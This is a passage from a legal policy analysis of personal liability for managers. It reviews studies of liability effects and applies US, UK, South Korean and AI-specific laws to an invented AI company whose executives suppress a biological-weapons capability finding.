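Sometimes no individual is guilty. Petrin describes US rulings in which courts added together what several employees knew and treated the total as the company's knowledge. This could make a company liable where each employee knew only some of the facts, as may have happened at General Motors, but it would not make any of them guilty. Petrin expects AI to move the law further in this direction, until managers' personal fault plays only a marginal role.

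### What changed when managers had more to lose

The most direct evidence comes from Ontario. Northstar Aerospace, which made aircraft parts there, contaminated its site with toxic chemicals and then sought bankruptcy protection. The province ordered the company's former directors and executives to pay for the clean-up, and in 2013 they settled for 4.75 million Canadian dollars of their own money. *Real Effects of Personal Liability* (Bucourt, 2026) compared factories in Ontario with factories in neighbouring Quebec, where the case had no legal force. Over the next three years, toxic releases in Ontario fell by 23 percent relative to Quebec.

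The two provinces had followed similar trends before the case, and Bucourt got about the same result when comparing factories within the same company. Large companies released less pollution per hour of operation, which suggests that they bought cleaner equipment. Small ones ran their factories for fewer hours. Bucourt found no sign that companies had moved production out of Ontario.

The study relies on releases that factories report themselves, so part of the fall could come from changes in reporting. Ontario's rule is also unusually harsh, because it applies without proof of fault and can make one wealthy director pay the whole bill. The study is therefore not a good reason to expect similar results from the $1,875 maximum fine for interference in aviation.

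In January 2009 Delaware's Supreme Court held that executives who do not sit on the board owe shareholders the same duties as directors, so shareholders can sue them for breaching those duties. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compared workplaces of companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces of other companies between 2006 and 2011. After the ruling, injury rates at the Delaware companies fell by about 8 to 11 percent relative to the others.

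The fall was larger at companies where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board, as we would expect if the ruling caused it, and smaller at companies short of money. The financial crisis happened at the same time, but the two groups' profits, share returns and employment growth did not diverge significantly. The study covers only two years after the ruling, and employers compile the injury records themselves.

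Uruguay made workplace safety violations by employers a crime, and reported injuries then fell by 23 percent, according to *Labor law and workplace injuries*. Only two employers were convicted under the law, so the study attributes the fall to deterrence. But it compares the periods just before and just after the law without a similar country as a control, so other changes at the time may have contributed. Employers who fear prosecution may also discourage workers from reporting injuries.

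*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) avoids relying on companies' own safety reports by studying New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Banks run by these men borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more money in the depression of 1873 to 1878 than banks whose managers had married earlier. Bankers who married later may also have been younger, which could explain some of the difference, but the effects were strongest where the law reduced a banker's liability most. The study also checked whether liability had held back useful investment. According to a research brief on the same work, whether nearby bankers had married before or after the law made no difference to local manufacturers' use of steam power.

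Personal liability also affects who is willing to serve as a director. India introduced it for independent directors, who have no other role in the company, and Bucourt cites a study described on Oxford Law Blogs (2020) as evidence that this drove them away. Bucourt found no similar departures of independent directors in Ontario, but directors worth more than $5 million and those with environmental expertise were more likely to leave. Losing the experts could make a board worse at spotting danger. However, pollution fell mostly at companies that had many wealthy directors before the case, so the wealthy directors who stayed seem to have responded to the risk.

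Other evidence is weaker. Deaths at work in South Korea barely fell in the first four years of its law on chief executives' liability, and reviews of the British banking regime have measured procedures and opinions more than conduct.

Large changes followed a single expensive case in Ontario and two convictions in Uruguay, which suggests that managers respond to a new and visible threat even when punishment is rare. The Ontario and Delaware studies followed companies for at most three years, so the effect may fade after that. They also measured harms frequent enough to count. A manager can see pollution fall within months, but may never learn whether a precaution prevented a disaster.

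### Whether insurance and indemnification blunt the threat

According to Bucourt, managers in North America rarely pay damages themselves, because indemnification and insurance usually cover them and courts tend to defer to their business judgment. Northstar's directors had to pay because their insurance excluded pollution and the bankrupt company could not indemnify them. In an earlier Ontario case, in 1992, directors of the shoe company Bata had to pay without help from the company or its insurers, but only 12,000 Canadian dollars.

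Companies in Ontario reacted to the Northstar case by buying more insurance for their directors than companies in Quebec. Pollution fell anyway, so the extra cover did not cancel the deterrent, perhaps because standard policies exclude environmental claims and the add-on products cover them imperfectly. The insurance may still have weakened the deterrent, but the study does not establish how much further pollution would have fallen without it.

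Polinsky and Shavell would allow insurance and indemnification if the manager's liability and the company's liability together equal the harm, because the company then has a reason not to protect its managers too much. This argument fails for a chemical company that can't pay for a disaster it causes. A law that forbids companies from reimbursing managers therefore makes most sense where the potential harm far exceeds the company's assets, although the company could still pay managers a higher salary in advance to make up for the risk.

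### Fear of punishment and hidden mistakes

Personal liability may also make people hide mistakes that others need to learn from. US aviation has tried to avoid this since the 1970s through a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. If a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and reports the mistake to NASA within ten days, the aviation regulator, the FAA, will normally not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it later finds a violation. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected air traffic controllers who reported their errors, and reports rose from a handful a year to hundreds.

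This approach, called "just culture", protects honest mistakes but not serious wrongdoing. NASA's system does not protect pilots from punishment for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and European Union law on aviation reports withdraws protection for wilful misconduct and for serious disregard of an obvious risk.

Many of the laws on managers are compatible with just culture because they punish people for hiding a danger or pressuring someone who might reveal it. Loh and Chu went to prison for failing to promptly report the dehumidifiers' defects. Fear of this kind of punishment gives a manager a reason to speak up.

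The conflict is greater under laws that punish the original mistake. A food company's president who reports contaminated products may provide evidence for his own conviction, since prosecutors do not have to prove that he knew about the contamination beforehand. Negligence rules create a milder version of this problem, because the manager has to decide whether to report before knowing whether a regulator will consider the mistake reasonable. Polinsky and Shavell add that if courts sometimes punish careful people by mistake, employees may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work.

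There is some evidence that liability can encourage disclosure. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that after the Delaware ruling, chief financial officers who did not sit on the board disclosed bad news earlier. But they were disclosing it to investors, who could sue over a delay. An engineer deciding whether to admit a mistake to a supervisor is in a different position.

A law can reduce the conflict by protecting the engineer who reports and punishing the manager who suppresses the report. The US law on interference does this only in part, because an inspector who fails to report a threat promptly can be fined, which gives her a reason never to mention it.

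## The rules compared on one set of facts at an AI company

Pellworth is an invented AI company based in California that earns $6 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. The events below are also invented. In its published safety framework, Pellworth promises not to release a model that can give expert help with biological weapons until it has added safeguards to block that help.

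On Monday 1 March 2027 the head of testing finishes a report concluding that the company's new model crosses this danger threshold. On Tuesday the vice-president she reports to shouts at her in front of her team and says he will move her to another job unless she changes the conclusion to "inconclusive". She refuses. On Wednesday she emails the report to the chief executive and warns that releasing the model without the safeguards would break the framework. He replies that the launch is going ahead, and on Friday 5 March Pellworth releases the model. Its public report leaves out the finding, and nobody tells a regulator. The vice-president has not carried out his threat, and nobody has yet misused the model.

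### The older laws, applied as if they covered AI

This comparison assumes that each older law covers AI, protects the head of testing as it protects the safety staff it already covers, and treats crossing the threshold as a reportable defect. Calling it a defect is questionable, since a model that can help make a weapon may be working as designed.

The vice-president's threat is the simplest part of the case. He berated her, threatened her and told her what conclusion he wanted, which is interference under section 44742 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code even though she refused. The FAA could fine him up to $1,875.

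An AI version of the US accounting law would treat the manager's threat as coercion, but only if it protected a company's own testers. The existing law mostly leaves out a company's own staff. British banking regulators could find that the manager lacked integrity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would struggle to act against him after the Tennessee Valley Authority ruling, because he has not yet changed the tester's pay or conditions.

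The case against the chief executive depends mostly on Wednesday's email. Under the nuclear rule he would have two days, until the day of the launch, to notify the regulator, and each day of deliberate silence after that could cost him about $372,000. Under consumer product law Pellworth's report was due on Tuesday, 24 hours after a clear result. Prosecutors could seek up to five years in prison for him, but they would have to show he knew that the law required a report. The email mentioned only the company's framework, whereas the Gree executives' lawyer had told them to report. The case would be much stronger if the email had also mentioned the legal duty.

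If the chief executive had to sign Pellworth's public report, as he would sign a listed company's accounts, he could face up to 20 years in prison for certifying a report he knew was misleading. Under food and drug law, prosecutors would not need the email, because he had the power to stop the release. Under US mine law, he would be liable for knowingly authorising the breach. South Korea's law would not apply unless the model caused deaths or serious injuries.

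### What actual AI law does with the same facts

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. Pellworth left out the most important result and broke its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If its report described the model as safe, it also made a misleading statement. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not protect Pellworth, because the chief executive had the finding in his inbox. Three violations at the maximum fine would cost Pellworth less than five hours of revenue.

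SB 53 would not require Pellworth to tell a regulator about the finding. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a test result does not meet the definition, which requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months, but only for risks from their internal use of a model. Pellworth's finding concerns what members of the public might do with the model.

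SB 53 is stronger on retaliation, and it protects the head of testing for warning the chief executive. A threat alone may not count as retaliation, but if the vice-president did move her, the head of testing could sue Pellworth and would have to show only that her warning contributed to the decision. Pellworth would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have moved her anyway. The court could order temporary relief during the case. But the vice-president would face a personal penalty only under California's older labour law.

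Pellworth would also be exposed in New York and in Illinois, whose law sets the same maximum fines and also takes effect in January 2027. New York originally set its maximum fines ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, but that deadline also applies only after an incident. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

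The European Commission's maximum fine is much larger, at 3 percent of turnover, or $180 million for Pellworth. The UK's Online Safety Act would matter only if Ofcom had demanded the test results.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require the public report to include the results of each risk assessment. Pellworth would face a further fine for each day it left the report uncorrected. An outside verifier would have access to Pellworth's unredacted records. A verifier who found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The chief executive would risk prison only if the Secretary then issued an order and he defied it.

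The table adds a last column for a version of the story in which the chief executive never hears of the finding.

| Law | Who is liable | What the authorities must prove | Maximum sanction | Who enforces | Chief executive liable if never told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (US) | Vice-president | He berated or threatened her, apparently to influence her work | $1,875 per violation | FAA | No |
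| Nuclear power (US) | Chief executive and vice-president | Each knew of the danger and consciously failed to report it | About $372,000 a day | NRC | No |
| Auditing (US): pressure | Vice-president | Deliberate pressure that he should have known could make the report misleading | Fine and a bar from serving as an officer | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No |
| Auditing (US): signature | Chief executive | He signed a report he knew was false | 20 years and $5 million | Federal prosecutors | Only in a civil case, if careless |
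| Banking (UK) | Chief executive and vice-president | Lack of integrity or care, or keeping the finding from the regulators | Fine based on income, and an industry ban | Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority | Yes, if he did not take reasonable steps |
| Consumer products (US) | Chief executive, and vice-president if he took part in withholding the report | Knew of the danger and of the duty to report it | 5 years | Federal prosecutors | No |
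| Food and drugs (US) | Chief executive, and vice-president if he could have stopped the release | Power to prevent the release | 1 year and $100,000, or 3 years and $250,000 with intent to mislead | Federal prosecutors | Yes |
| Mine safety (US) | Chief executive | He knowingly authorised the breach | 1 year | Mine safety regulators and federal prosecutors | Civil penalty, if he had reason to know |
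| Serious accidents (South Korea) | Chief executive, once the model kills or seriously injures people | He neglected the safety system, and the neglect caused the harm | For a death, 1 year or more in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won, or both | Prosecutors | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Pellworth | It omitted the result, broke its framework or misled the public | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | No |
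| New York and Illinois | Pellworth | Similar breaches | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorneys general | No |
| EU AI Act | Pellworth | It broke the rules for general-purpose models | 3 percent of turnover | European Commission | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Pellworth | It omitted the result or knowingly gave a false impression | $1 million per violation per day | Federal and state attorneys general | No |

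### If nobody tells the chief executive

In this version the vice-president falsely tells the head of testing that he has passed on her report, so she never sends the email. The chief executive approves the launch after reading in a summary that testing is complete.

The chief executive is now not liable under any rule that requires him to have known. The vice-president becomes the most senior person who knew, so he alone faces the nuclear penalty and the prison term under consumer product law. That seems fair if he deceived his boss, but less fair if the chief executive had made it clear for years that he did not want bad news before a launch.

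Under food and drug law the chief executive is liable in both versions, unless he can show that he was powerless to prevent the release. British regulators would have to prove that he did not do what a reasonable chief executive would have done. They would have a good case, because asking for the results of the most dangerous test would have taken minutes. They also penalised Carlos Abarca of TSB for relying on an assurance he had not examined. Australia's due diligence duty would lead to a similar inquiry.

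If the chief executive had told staff not to send him test results, a criminal jury might treat his deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as the judge in David Geisen's trial allowed. The NRC's misconduct rule would probably still not apply to him.

The AI laws lead to the same result in both versions, because Pellworth knew about the finding through the vice-president and the head of testing. The company pays, and the chief executive faces no personal penalty, whether or not he read the email.

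### What the regimes share and where they differ

Unlike the AI statutes, each older law places a duty or penalty on a person investigators can identify, such as a supervisor, a signatory or the officer who runs the business. South Korea's law is the only one in the table under which investigators would have to wait until the model had seriously harmed people.

The laws differ most in why they choose that person. Laws based on an act work well in the first version because witnesses heard the threat and the email is dated. In the second version they reach only the vice-president. Laws based on position reach the chief executive in both versions, but they may punish one who ran careful checks and was deceived. Requiring a signature gives him a reason to ask before the launch, but if he asks and the vice-president lies to him, he has not knowingly signed anything false. Combining the signature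 with a duty to take reasonable steps would cover an executive who signs without asking, which is roughly what the SEC's civil rule on certifications already allows.

The rules differ in how clearly they define when the duty to report begins. Pellworth's threshold is unusually clear because the company wrote it down before the test. The standard in consumer product law requires more judgment but is harder for a company to put off. The British duty to tell regulators what they would reasonably expect to know covers almost anything serious, but managers have to guess its limits.

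Enforcement also depends on who learns of a problem first. Food inspectors themselves saw the rodents in John Park's warehouse, whereas the FAA normally learns of a threat from an office inside the manufacturer. SB 53 has the same weakness as the aviation law. If the head of testing used Pellworth's anonymous channel to accuse the vice-president, the company would have to keep her report from him, but the chief executive who wanted the launch would see it.

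### What a rule for AI leaders would have to decide

A rule against pressure would need to define safety staff. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That covers the head of testing, but not an outside tester or an engineer on another team who happens to find the same danger. According to the California Legislature's analysis, contractors lost their protection during the bill's passage. Outside testers are easy to pressure because a developer can decline to hire them again. The SEC treats a similar threat against auditors as improper influence.

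Lawmakers would also have to decide whose pressure counts. The accounting rule covers directors and people acting under their direction. It fits AI companies better than the aviation rule because investors and board members also have a large stake in launch dates. Her duties could also conflict without anyone threatening her, for example if her bonus depended on shipping the model by the end of March. In that case, fining the company would make more sense than fining whoever wrote the bonus scheme.

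The rule would then have to say which findings people must report and when. Anthropic's draft bill would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Pellworth's result might not qualify on the Monday, since a model still inside the company is arguably not an imminent danger to anyone outside it. It might qualify by the Friday, but the model would already be public. A duty that began when a model crossed the developer's own threshold would avoid the argument over whether the danger was imminent.

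The deadline matters as much as the trigger. Ten working days from 1 March, the time the consumer regulator normally allows for investigation, would end on 15 March, well after the launch. A 72-hour deadline would end on 4 March, one day before the launch. But a company in a hurry could release the model the same afternoon as the test, so the rule would need to forbid release until the regulator has the finding. The clock should also start when any member of the safety staff has the result, rather than when someone completes a document about it, as in nuclear law.

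Investigators need to be independent of the people they investigate. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes government examiners for every covered developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. A whistleblower's report could prompt an extra examination. ARI argues that no healthy market in private verifiers exists yet, so the government would have to do the work itself at first. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose their verifiers, but the verifiers must be licensed and must send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. Simultaneous reporting would have helped here by giving Pellworth's executives no chance to edit the finding.

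ARI would also require each developer to name an officer responsible for its framework. This resembles a British bank's statement of responsibilities, and investigators would not have to argue over who was in charge. But an officer without authority over launches would be easy to blame for other people's decisions, so the rule should either give the officer the power to stop a release or require the officer to be the chief executive.

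Finally, the rule would have to protect honest disagreement. Suppose the vice-president had calmly told the head of testing that her results were unreliable because the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, and asked her to run the test again. He might have been right, and a good tester would want to know. The rule could let him dispute her method but forbid him to threaten her job. It could also let the chief executive overrule her, provided that he sent the regulator her report and his reasons before the launch. If he turned out to be wrong, he could then defend himself with a dated record of his judgment, which he would not have if he had hidden the finding.

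That protection should have limits. If it followed SB 53's exception for misleading statements, a sincere but reckless belief that the model was harmless would not qualify. Legal advice rightly counted in Joseph Shea's favour at the Tennessee Valley Authority, but a rule that treated any legal memo as a defence would encourage companies to order one before every launch. Protecting the person who reports also reduces the risk that fear of punishment will keep mistakes hidden.

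### Whether AI safety is too unsettled for such rules

The older laws rely on agreed standards. Aircraft must match an approved design, dehumidifier plastics had to pass a known flame test, and accountants have a rulebook. AI has few such standards, and developers write many of them themselves. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk practices while the state checks their claims, because rules written too early could lock in bad policies. ARI replies that if companies define safety on their own terms, there are no standards at all. In September 2026 senators were discussing a duty on AI companies to take reasonable precautions, but Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

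The objection is a strong one against a duty to take reasonable steps, particularly if breaking it could lead to prison. A jury would judge Pellworth's chief executive after a disaster, and experts would disagree about how much a test score predicts and which safeguards he should have added. A careful executive could not know in advance what the jury would expect.

It is much weaker against a ban on threats. To decide whether the vice-president broke the aviation rule, the FAA would need to know what he said and how a reasonable person would understand it, but not whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The FAA proposed a fine over pressure on inspectors in South Carolina even though it found that the inspectors had made sure the aircraft were safe.

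A ban on concealment is almost as easy to apply. The head of testing concluded that the model passed the company's threshold, and the public report left this out. Both facts are true whether or not the threshold was well chosen. Such a ban is still needed when standards are agreed. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found formal compliance alongside "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

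The reply does not fully solve the problem, because a ban on hiding findings still needs a definition of a reportable finding. If the definition relies on each company's thresholds, a company could set them so high, or word them so loosely, that no test result ever crosses them. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This makes it public when a company raises a threshold just before a launch, but it does not stop the launch. ARI proposes that the government set minimum standards that can be raised but never lowered. That would work for the clearest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before experts agree on the rest.

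Under a ban on concealment, an executive could also release a dangerous model openly. If Pellworth had published the finding and launched anyway, it would have broken its own framework under SB 53, but the chief executive would not have violated the ban. Only a rule about the release itself would cover his conduct, and to apply that rule, courts would need some idea of what a responsible company does.

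In claims for damages, courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety standards or customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). But following common practice does not always excuse a company. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 US case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

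However, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on general-purpose AI models and expected different states to reach different answers. That uncertainty is tolerable when a company pays compensation and can insure against it, but harder to accept when a person may go to prison. Lawmakers could therefore start with personal penalties for threats and concealment, and enforce the reasonable steps test only through civil fines until courts and regulators have worked out what it requires.
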